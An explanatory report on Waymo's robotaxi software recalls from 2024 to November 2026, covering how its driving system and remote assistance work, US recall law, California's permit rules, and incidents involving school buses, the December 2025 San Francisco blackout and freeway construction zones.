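# Waymo's November 2026 software recalls and San Francisco service pauses

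## How Waymo's cars drive and what a software recall is

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which carry passengers with no human driver in the car. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which grants permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The decision became public on November 17, when Kelety (2026) reported it for the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On November 19 Waymo filed two software recalls, which are formal notices to the federal road safety regulator that software has a safety defect. One concerned cars that entered freeway lanes or ramps closed to traffic, usually for road works. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for a person directing traffic by hand. Both recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, all of Waymo's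 driverless cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo also stopped all rides in San Francisco that week, and again on November 23, because of flooding. These pauses were unrelated to the recalls, although headlines ran the events together.

### The service in late 2026

The fleet had grown by about half since the start of the year. In February, Waymo reported that it had 3,000 vehicles giving more than 400,000 rides a week (*Advice, not control*, 2026). Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cited a report by the news site Semafor that the company planned to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. The November recall figure is far below that target.

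Most of Waymo's cars are in California. Bloomberg estimated in September that there were more than 1,200 around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens in some newer cities, as repeated in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data analyzed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If cars elsewhere carried riders at the same rate, the national total would have been roughly 600,000 a week, though that estimate relies on another estimate.

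Sources differ on how many cities Waymo serves. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave 14 in September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. In November, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gave 15 metro areas. They agree that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

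### From the sensors to the steering

In November, Waymo recalled its automated driving system (ADS), the sensors, computers and software that drive the car. Waymo calls it the Waymo Driver and installs it in vehicles that other companies build. Two generations were on the road. The fifth runs on the electric Jaguar I-PACE, and the sixth runs on a van called the Ojai. Waymo (2026) announced in February that the sixth generation was ready to drive without a person at the wheel. By July, the company was also testing the sixth generation on the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board, according to an update from Waymo (2026).

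The newer system has fewer sensors. Electrek counted 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, compared with 29 cameras and five lidars in the fifth generation. Waymo says fewer cameras can cover the same view because each new one has a 17-megapixel sensor. Waymo (2024) said the full set of sensors has a range of up to 500 meters. In June 2026, only fifth-generation cars could drive on freeways without a human driver, but that had changed by the fall. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reported that the incidents behind the freeway recall in November involved both generations. Because the two generations carry different sensors, the cause is more likely to be the software than the sensors.

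The fullest public descriptions of that software are Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Both are company blog posts and are promotional in places, but they describe specifically what each part does. The sequence in which the parts work is easier to follow with an ordinary example. A Waymo car is driving at night in the right-hand lane of a freeway, a road crew has begun to close that lane, and the car is approaching the first cone.

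The car's sensors first have to detect the cone. Cameras capture color and text, such as the orange of the cone or the words on a sign. Lidar sends out laser pulses and uses their reflections to measure shape and distance, with what Waymo says is millimeter precision. Radar uses radio waves to track speed, and it keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view. The sensors' fields of view overlap, so one can detect what another misses, but a truck just ahead can hide the cone from all of them. By the time the truck changes lanes, the car may be very close to the cone.

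The car also carries a stored map of the roads, detailed enough to show individual lanes. Waymo calls the map a "prior", a statistical term for what one believes before seeing new evidence. The map lets the computer focus on what is new, such as Waymo's examples of a sudden detour and a temporary stop sign. Tonight, the map still shows the right-hand lane as open because it was open this afternoon. If the software gives the map too much weight, it may treat the lane as open despite a few cones.

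Perception software identifies objects from the sensor measurements. One component, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to produce a set of objects and their attributes. It has to be fast. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, as saying that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. A second, slower component interprets the scene as a whole. It is a vision-language model, which is related to chatbots but handles images as well as text, and Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. In Waymo's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire, and the model can give the rest of the system a hint to turn around or take another route, even though the lane past the fire may be clear. Waymo also uses the model to interpret police officers'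 hand signals. The company acknowledges that such models are too slow to control the car in real time and have too little sense of space to do it alone.

Software needs both kinds of perception to handle traffic cones. A single cone on a freeway may have fallen off a truck, in which case the car should steer around it. Ten cones in a slanting line mean that the lane is ending. Software could detect and correctly locate all ten and still miss the closure, because it also has to interpret what the crew meant by arranging them that way.

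Prediction and planning come next. In Waymo's design, a component called the world decoder forecasts what other road users will do and also generates the car's own path, or trajectory. A diagram that Tsui (2026) presented to an engineering conference in *ML at Waymo* shows both coming out of the same box. Suppose the car should slow down and merge behind a van in the next lane. If the software wrongly expects the van to brake, merging looks dangerous, and driving straight ahead between two cones onto empty asphalt looks safe by comparison. The planner can also weigh the dangers badly when the forecast is correct. Waymo has acknowledged a fault of this kind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote for an earlier recall in June, traces drives into freeway construction zones to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure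 to recognize the zone, or to both. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error, but an outside observer can't tell them apart.

Before the car moves, a separate safety layer makes a final check of every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says this layer acts as a "hard backstop", but it seems unlikely to keep the car out of the closed lane in this example. A path between two cones hits nothing, so it should pass any collision test. The path is illegal only because the lane is closed, and the layer presumably cannot apply that rule unless some part of the system has already recognized the closure.

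### Remote assistance

When the driving system cannot determine with confidence what to do, staff outside the car can respond to queries from the car or suggest a path. Waymo calls this remote assistance. The most detailed account is Waymo's letter of February 17, 2026, answering questions from Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. Senator Markey's office (2026) published the letter along with replies from other companies.

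About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. Roughly half of Waymo's agents worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. Agents respond to requests from the ADS rather than watching the cars. An agent with the right certification picks up each request, answers within seconds, and then returns to the pool. Some requests are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others require a path around an obstacle. Waymo wrote that in the vast majority of cases, the system resolves the issue itself before an agent answers. A US-based group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions and the police.

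Waymo says that none of this is remote driving. Its agents cannot steer, and the ADS can reject their suggestions. The closest thing to an exception is a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had never used it outside training.

The software has to start any request for help, and it contacts an agent when it meets something ambiguous. If the car approaching the cone mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the software detects no ambiguity, and nobody is watching who might notice the mistake. Every company that Senator Markey questioned claimed that its system would ignore dangerous suggestions from agents, but his office responded that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident with a Waymo car "casts doubt on this claim". The public doesn't know how often the cars request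 help, because Waymo declined to tell Markey, citing trade secrets.

### What a software recall is

The core legal duties in a recall are to report a safety defect and repair it free of charge, though most car owners think of a recall as a letter in the mail and a trip to the dealer. The reports go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that also investigates defects.

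Usually the manufacturer decides that a defect exists. Under section 30118 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a company that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the Secretary of Transportation, on whose behalf NHTSA acts. The Secretary may also act first by making an initial decision that a defect exists, but must then give the company a chance to argue otherwise. After a final decision that there is a defect, the Secretary must order the company to notify owners and fix the problem.

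In November, Waymo told the press that it had filed "two voluntary recalls". The recalls were voluntary in the sense that no federal order forced the company to file them. But once a company has concluded that it has a safety defect, it must report the defect and provide a remedy, the permanent fix that the recall promises.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) gives a company five working days to report a safety defect. The clock starts when someone determines that the defect is related to safety, which can be well after the first incident. Until then, the only legal standard is good faith. In the June recall, the earliest event in Waymo's chronology dates from April 11, the company's Safety Board decided on a recall on June 8, and the acknowledgment letter from NHTSA (2026) dates the report to June 12. Waymo met the deadline by reporting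 four days after the decision, which came eight weeks after that first event.

The document itself, the recall report, can arrive in pieces. The first version must name the manufacturer, identify the affected vehicles or equipment and how they differ from those left out, and describe the defect and its risk. The company adds the rest as it confirms it:

- the number of vehicles or items, and the estimated share that actually have the defect
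- a chronology of the events that led to the decision
- the remedy, and the dates for notifying owners and dealers

If new information alters which vehicles are affected, how many there are or the remedy, the company has another five working days to amend the report, so recall figures and descriptions sometimes change after the first news stories.

Parts of the form are an odd fit for robotaxis. In the June report, the recalled item is a piece of equipment, the "5th Generation ADS", rather than the Jaguar it is installed in. The estimated share with the defect is 100 percent, because a fault in shared software is present in every car that runs it, including the thousands that have never encountered the situation that exposes it. The share might be small for a physical defect, such as a cracked casting or a bad batch of airbags. The section on notifying owners is empty because Waymo owns all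 the cars.

The statute requires notice and repair, but a recall does not by itself oblige a company to park its fleet in the meantime. Waymo can send the repair out as a software update. In June it started an update on the 16th, and by the 29th every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* noted that the cars also stayed in service during an earlier recall, in December 2025, while Waymo fixed the software. When a fix is not ready, Waymo can temporarily limit where or when the cars drive, which NHTSA accepts for a while. In May 2026 NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall over cars driving into standing water for which Waymo had only an interim measure, and asked for the final remedy in an amended report.

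A software update is quick to install but harder to check than a physical repair such as a new brake hose, which a mechanic can inspect. Much of Waymo's driving behavior comes from training. The company says that an automated critic flags poor driving, engineers generate better alternatives and train the software on them, and a simulator tests the result before release. Those tests can show that the software now handles the closures engineers thought to include, but not closures laid out in ways nobody has simulated. NHTSA can examine whether a remedy was adequate through a follow-up procedure called a recall query. It opened one into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on November 9 over school bus safety, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported.

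### Who controls what

NHTSA oversees safety defects but does not license robotaxis, so a company can complete a recall to the agency's satisfaction and still lose access to a state's roads.

In California that access depends on the DMV, which issues separate permits for testing and for deployment. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, reports that when cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, were blocking streets in August 2023, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit. It instead negotiated a voluntary halving of the fleet. Since April 28, 2026, new rules have let the DMV restrict a company by road type, area, weather, hours or number of cars, or require a person in the vehicle. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on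 how it has addressed the problem. The freeway ban of November 11 was a restriction by road type, and Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets. The DMV has no power outside California, but Waymo chose to suspend freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", according to its statement to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

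A different state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, approves paid passenger service. The monthly ride counts also come from the commission.

San Francisco has more Waymo cars than any other city but very little say over them. In January 2023 its County Transportation Authority wrote to the commission about 911 calls over stopped and erratic driverless cars, and asked it to reject Waymo's plan for commercial service throughout the city, which the Authority could not block itself. A 2024 state law has since given local officials some ways to deal with cars on the spot. Emergency officials can send a company an electronic message to keep its cars out of an area, and a police officer who sees a traffic violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because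 the car's driving posed a danger of injury.

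## Earlier recalls and the San Francisco blackout, 2024 to 2025

Waymo filed its first recall in February 2024 and its seventh and eighth on November 19, 2026. In the table, the dates, vehicle counts and remedies for the first six come from the recall reports. The vehicle count for the November pair comes from Rivers, and the date comes from a Waymo statement that Wilkins quoted.

| Filed | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy |
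|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Wrongly predicted the path of a vehicle under tow at an angle | Software update, December 20, 2023 to January 12, 2024 |
| June 10, 2024 | 672 | Could hit poles standing in the drivable area | Software and map updates, complete by June 6, 2024 |
| May 12, 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Software update, November 7 to December 26, 2024 |
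| December 10, 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still showed its stop signals | Software update, November 5 to 17, 2025 |
| May 6, 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Only an interim restriction at the time of filing |
| June 12, 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update, June 16 to 29, 2026, with operational changes |
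| November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Changes to how the ADS handles closed lanes, after a first software change on November 6 |
| November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for people directing traffic by hand | Changes to how the ADS handles manual traffic control |

The June 2026 recall was Waymo's sixth. Some news stories called it the fourth, probably because they started counting in 2025 and left out the two small recalls of 2024. Amended reports can also cause miscounts. NHTSA published a version of the June 2026 report dated June 17 and later one dated July 2, but both have the same recall number and count as one recall.

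The number of vehicles per recall rose tenfold in under three years, mainly because the fleet grew. Adding the counts together overstates how many cars were affected, because the same cars were recalled repeatedly. The first six counts total 13,057, more than four times the 3,000 cars Waymo had in February 2026.

In 2024 and 2025, Waymo updated every affected car before filing a recall report. It finished the updates four days before filing the utility pole recall and more than four months before filing the gates and chains recall. In May and June 2026, it reversed the order and filed before repairing the cars, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows for the flood recall.

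### A towed truck, a pole and a year of gates

The first recall followed two collisions with the same pickup truck. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car with the same software hit the pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that does not track behind the vehicle pulling it. The company called the situation "exceptionally rare", and it discussed the collisions with NHTSA on five dates before its Safety Board decided to report them.

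In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the crash required several conditions at once. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, in the car's intended path, and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The perception software had also assigned the pole a "low damage score", and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around. Waymo corrected the software and the map. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, objected that Waymo had still not explained how peer review, simulation and road testing had all missed the low score for utility poles before the crash.

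The May 2025 recall took much longer. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024 and cited seven collisions with gates or chains, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo then told the agency about nine more. None of the 16 caused an injury. The last happened on December 11, 2024, almost five weeks after Waymo began installing the new software and two weeks before it finished. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo did not say whether that car already had the update. It claimed only that the new version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

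### The school bus recall

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The bus signals with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and drivers must wait until the signals end. In September 2025 the Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped school bus, according to The Robot Report. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on October 17. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason for the evaluation and estimates the number of affected cars at 2,000.

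In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a feature designed to keep the ADS from getting in the way of certain "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. Software that Waymo released on August 20, 2025, and installed widely in mid-September changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the ADS in a car stopped or slowing for a school bus could determine that the car was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out.

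The earliest event that Waymo later traced to this fault occurred on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On October 30, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule. The update reached the cars in stages between November 5 and 17. It stopped the ADS from prioritizing the bus's supposed need to move over the requirement to remain stopped, and it included other improvements to driving around school buses.

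By then the Austin Independent School District in Texas had counted 19 violations since the school year began, which it listed in a letter dated November 20. Government Technology quoted the letter's description of the worst case, in which a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, "while the student was still in the road". The district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended" and asked the company to stop driving around schools at pickup and drop-off times. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

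Waymo refused to stop operating at those times. According to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, NHTSA emailed the company on November 24 to ask whether it had stopped or planned to, and whether it had put a software fix in place. On December 1, the district reported another violation, involving a bus that was loading students. The next day, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. On December 3, NHTSA sent Waymo a formal request for information about the incidents, due January 20.

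Waymo announced the recall on December 5 and filed it on December 10. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service around schools. The recall therefore required no further work on the cars, although the district had reported a new violation four days before the announcement.

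### Whether the violations stopped

The violations continued, though the number depends on when the count begins. Austin's letter reported at least five after Waymo said it had issued an update. Several of those may have involved cars that did not yet have the new software, because the last car received it only three days before the letter was written. A stricter count starts on November 17, when the last car was updated. In mid-December, Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) and The Washington Times (2025) both reported at least three violations in Austin after that date. A later article, thevergetoday's *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi*, reported at least four since the update.

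Waymo's recall report lists only the 12 citations that the company had traced to the fault with priority vehicles, all for events between September 25 and November 14. Austin's school district alone had issued 20 by December 5, according to CBS News figures that The Washington Times repeated. At least eight of the district's citations were therefore missing from Waymo's list, either because Waymo thought they had another cause or because it had not yet established one. Waymo's count could fall to zero while its cars still passed school buses for other reasons.

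On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came to a bus that had stopped on the other side of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate, describes what followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), using video from the scene. The car was the first vehicle traveling in its direction to stop. Its automated driving system then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

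This failure differed from the one Waymo had described in its recall. The ADS had stopped correctly and identified the right question, but an agent gave the wrong answer. The system accepted it, although Waymo says the ADS can reject such suggestions. Changing how the software treats priority vehicles could not have prevented this mistake. It called for better training for agents, a better view of the scene for them, or a rule that the car stays stopped when its cameras detect a stop arm. The district reported another violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

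Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop on East Oltorf Street, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Education Week (2026) noted that some other security videos showed human drivers passing buses alongside driverless cars. This helps explain why Waymo's Safety Board looked at human behavior, and it matters for judging how much danger the cars added. It matters less for judging whether the repair worked, because Waymo had promised that its cars would stay stopped.

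On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier evaluation and opened the recall query, which it announced three days later. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 17, 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. This does not establish that the update had no effect, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the repair, while the period afterward was nearly a year long. If there were ten incidents in those two months and 15 in the following 12, for example, 60 percent would fall after the update even though the monthly rate had dropped by three-quarters. More cars on the road would also raise the later number, and school holidays would lower it.

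The numbers would settle much of this, but NHTSA has marked both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) pointed out that the public summary shows only eight citations from Austin, compared with the district's 19 violations, and could not explain the gap. If the agency included most of Austin's 19, nearly all of which came before the rollout ended, a majority after the rollout would mean around 20 later incidents, far more than the handful that became public. If it left most of them out, the later number could be small.

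Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March, a claim that *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reported. This is the best evidence that the situation improved, but it is limited because a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car, and schools were closed for the summer during part of the period. The claim also covers only the months after March, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the November 2025 update. If the violations did stop in the spring, a change Waymo made after that update may be the reason.

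Austin was unusually well placed to detect violations. Its school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to a trade article that the Oregon Legislature reproduced. Los Angeles schools told Education Week they had no documented violations, but a district with cameras on fewer buses will document fewer violations even if the cars drive the same way. Citation counts may therefore not be a fair way to compare cities.

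According to the same article, Austin lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers to test the software directly, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. A district official said there were "another two or three violations" afterward. A test of that size could catch a fault that appears nearly every time but would easily miss an occasional one. A car that fails once in 100 encounters has about a 60 percent chance of completing 50 trial runs without an error. A parking lot also leaves out other traffic, and the original fault depended on how the ADS predicted the intentions of vehicles around it.

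Showing convincingly whether the update worked would require the number of times Waymo cars encountered a school bus with its signals on, before and after the update, and the software version and cause for each violation. Waymo has the vehicle data, which can be checked independently against footage from the bus cameras. NHTSA's query covers both the adequacy of the remedy and the causes of the later incidents, so it could combine this evidence. NHTSA has not yet found that the repair failed.

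### The blackout of December 20, 2025

Remote assistance had a different problem in San Francisco between the school bus recall and the wrong answer in Austin. On Saturday, December 20, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in the city, and traffic lights went dark across whole neighborhoods. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and stayed there, and some blocked traffic on streets that were already jammed. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday evening.

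California drivers must treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign for every direction, and Waymo had programmed its cars to do the same. In a blog post on December 23, the company wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday. But at some dark lights, the ADS requested confirmation of what it had detected from a remote assistance agent before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks when it had far fewer cars. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers.

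A small group of agents can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. A blackout, unlike a double-parked truck, gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Suppose 70 agents are on duty, roughly Waymo's usual number, and each request takes 30 seconds. If 700 cars need help at the same time, the last request is finished after five minutes, compared with 30 seconds if only 70 cars need help. Meanwhile, the stopped cars slow everything behind them, including other Waymo cars, which may then need help too.

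Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power outages, so that the ADS could treat a dark traffic light as part of a known outage and cross more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and work more closely with city officials. Waymo did not file a recall over the blackout, so the episode is not in the table above, even though it disrupted far more traffic than the utility pole or towed pickup incidents.

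The change makes the cars less dependent on agents during a widespread outage but leaves more decisions to the software. The Austin case shows that an agent's confirmation is not always a safeguard, but a dark intersection can be harder for the software to interpret than a four-way stop. Police officers often direct traffic by hand at dark intersections, so a car that correctly recognizes the outage must still detect the officer and follow the hand signals.

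## The first recall over closed freeways, April to August 2026

Waymo first opened freeway rides to the public on November 12, 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It was the country's first driverless highway service, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Riders who had opted in to new features got access first. Waymo had already carried employees and their guests on freeways for more than a year, as KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reported, and Dolgov called driverless freeway travel "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master". By May 2026, Waymo also offered freeway rides in Miami.

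Freeways matter to Waymo because its markets are spread out. The company expected them to cut ride times by up to 50 percent, according to a TechCrunch article excerpted in Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Now Giving Rides On Freeways*, and it needed them to serve San Francisco's airport. On the day it launched freeway rides, Waymo also extended its Bay Area service down the Peninsula to San Jose, a trip few people would make on surface streets, according to its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). When Waymo later suspended freeway rides, some customers reported switching to Uber, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*.

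The service ran 24 hours a day, so it also ran at night, when road crews close many lanes and ramps.

### Thirteen cars in construction zones

Waymo listed 13 incidents on three dates in the recall report that NHTSA published in June 2026. On April 11, one car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that separated their lane from a closed one and entered freeway lanes with active construction.

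Waymo described the Phoenix construction zones as "pre-planned", and the state does publish such closures. For the weekend of the first incident, the Arizona Department of Transportation (2026) listed closed ramps from Interstate 17 to the westbound Loop 101, and others along Interstate 10. The following weekend's *Weekend Freeway Travel Advisory* (Arizona Department of Transportation, 2026) listed an on-ramp to Loop 101 as closed from 9 p.m. on April 19, and one to Interstate 17 as closed from 11:30 that night until mid-June. Waymo did not identify the ramps its cars used, so they may not be the ones listed. Still, if the closures were planned and published, Waymo could have routed its cars around them before their cameras detected any signs.

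The incidents came in clusters, which is typical of cars that run the same software, because when one misreads a closure, the next to arrive is likely to misread it too. Waymo did not say whether the seven Bay Area cars entered at the same place.

Elliot Slade, a San Francisco resident, was riding home with his fiancée in one of the Bay Area cars, according to The Washington Times (2026). In ABC7 San Francisco's *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (2026), he said the car reached road works on Highway 101 about five minutes into the trip. He said it tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". The car sped along for around 20 seconds before pulling over, according to Tangermann's *Waymo Pulled Its Cars From the Freeway After One Fled Police*, which retells Slade's CBS News interview.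 A Waymo representative then asked over the car's speakers whether the couple wanted to continue, but they did not want to.

Accounts conflict on whether a remote operator took over Slade's car. BroBible's *Waymo Passenger Documents Terrifying Ride As Robotaxi Flees Police* quoted posts in which Slade wrote that "a remote operator or something" came on just before the car left its lane and told the couple to keep their seat belts on. SFist (2026) reported that a second video from Slade showed a remote operator taking over the car. The quoted posts establish only that the couple heard a voice. Waymo had told Senator Markey in February that its agents cannot steer, and it did not list remote assistance among the causes in the recall report.

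No one was killed or injured in these incidents, but construction zones are dangerous. *WZPlanner* (2026), a research paper on planning paths through work zones, argues for specialized software by citing federal figures of 891 deaths in US work zones in 2022, including 742 drivers or passengers and 145 pedestrians or cyclists. Those figures cover all traffic, nearly all of it with human drivers.

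### How a car detects a closed lane

A car's first chance to detect a closure comes before it reaches the site. Detailed maps are little help because mapmakers do not update them often enough to capture temporary road works, according to *Framework and Multi-modal Dataset for Roadwork Zone Detection and Geo-localization* (2026). Closure data from road agencies can fill part of the gap. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 San Francisco that agencies working on highways already feed data into exchanges that connect to vehicles.

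Such a feed can warn that a ramp will close at 9 p.m., but it is less useful for showing the exact shape of the closure. A crew may start late, finish early or move the cones as the work advances. *V2I Work Zone Geometry Reconstruction with Pose-Conditioned UWB Range Denoising* (2026) notes that the official feeds are static while layouts change rapidly, and proposes mounting small radio units on the cones so that a passing car can measure its distance to each one. Until road crews use something similar, the car has to work out the layout with its own sensors.

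It may not have long to do so. At 65 mph a car covers 29 meters a second. With a clear view to the full 500-meter range of Waymo's sensors, it would have about 17 seconds before reaching a cone. If a truck ahead hid the cone until the car was 60 meters away, it would have about two seconds.

The software has to read orange signs as well as find them, because a sign may mean that a lane ends in half a mile, that a ramp is closed, or only that workers are nearby. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading general-purpose vision models of the time did poorly in work zones. Training on the paper's collection of work-zone scenes raised the rate at which software discovered work zones nearly thirteenfold and improved its reading of signs. These gains are encouraging, but they also show that models learn little of this skill from ordinary images.

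The same is true of cones and barriers. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, drove a car with lidar and six cameras through a 6 to 7 km construction corridor on a German highway, by day and by night, and had people label more than 12,000 frames. They trained three kinds of detector, once on ordinary driving and once on the work-zone recordings, and tested each on parts of the corridor not used in training. The table gives a combined score out of 100 for finding objects and getting their position, size and direction right.

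| Detector | Ordinary training, day | Ordinary training, night | Work-zone training, day | Work-zone training, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 55.8 | 48.9 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| Cameras only | 22.4 | 15.2 | 43.5 | 44.0 |
| Lidar and cameras | 15.7 | 24.5 | 76.6 | 77.7 |

Every detector did much better after work-zone training, but some of that gain must come from familiarity with the site, since the training and test recordings came from the same corridor. The day and night columns are not strictly comparable, because the researchers left rare kinds of object out of the night test. The gap between lidar and cameras is harder to attribute to the test's design. Waymo's cars carry both sensors, and the company has far more data than a university team, so it would be surprising if the cars often failed to detect a cone at all.

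Even when the software detects every cone, it still has to determine which side of the line is closed. Cones and beacons often stand far apart and at irregular intervals, which leaves the edge of the zone unclear, according to *Framework and Multi-modal Dataset for Roadwork Zone Detection and Geo-localization*. If they stand 80 feet apart, a 16-foot car can easily pass between two of them.

A self-driving car also has to keep track of whether it is in a work zone, because a closed lane can run for miles, with long stretches where no worker, truck or sign is in view. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) criticizes most existing systems for judging one frame at a time, without tracking whether the car is approaching, entering, driving through or leaving a work zone. A car with that weakness could pass the last visible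 cone and accelerate onto the smooth, empty asphalt ahead.

### A missed ramp closure and a gap between cones

The recall report listed two causes that could apply separately or together, a failure to recognize the construction zone and "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards. Waymo said the cars in the April incidents in Phoenix "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs, but it did not rule out either cause for the seven Bay Area cars.

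In a hypothetical recognition failure, a Waymo car is heading at 10 p.m. for an on-ramp that a crew closed an hour earlier. The stored map still shows the ramp as open. The cameras pick up a sign on a stand beside the entrance, and the software identifies it as a construction sign but misses the words "ramp closed". Because construction signs also stand beside many open roads, the software treats the ramp as open, and the planner follows the route up it. That is the right choice given the information the planner received, so improving the planner would not change it.

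Remote assistance would probably not help either, because the software would not request it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that encounters an unusual arrangement of cones and contacts an agent to confirm which lane they close, but nothing seems unusual in the on-ramp example.

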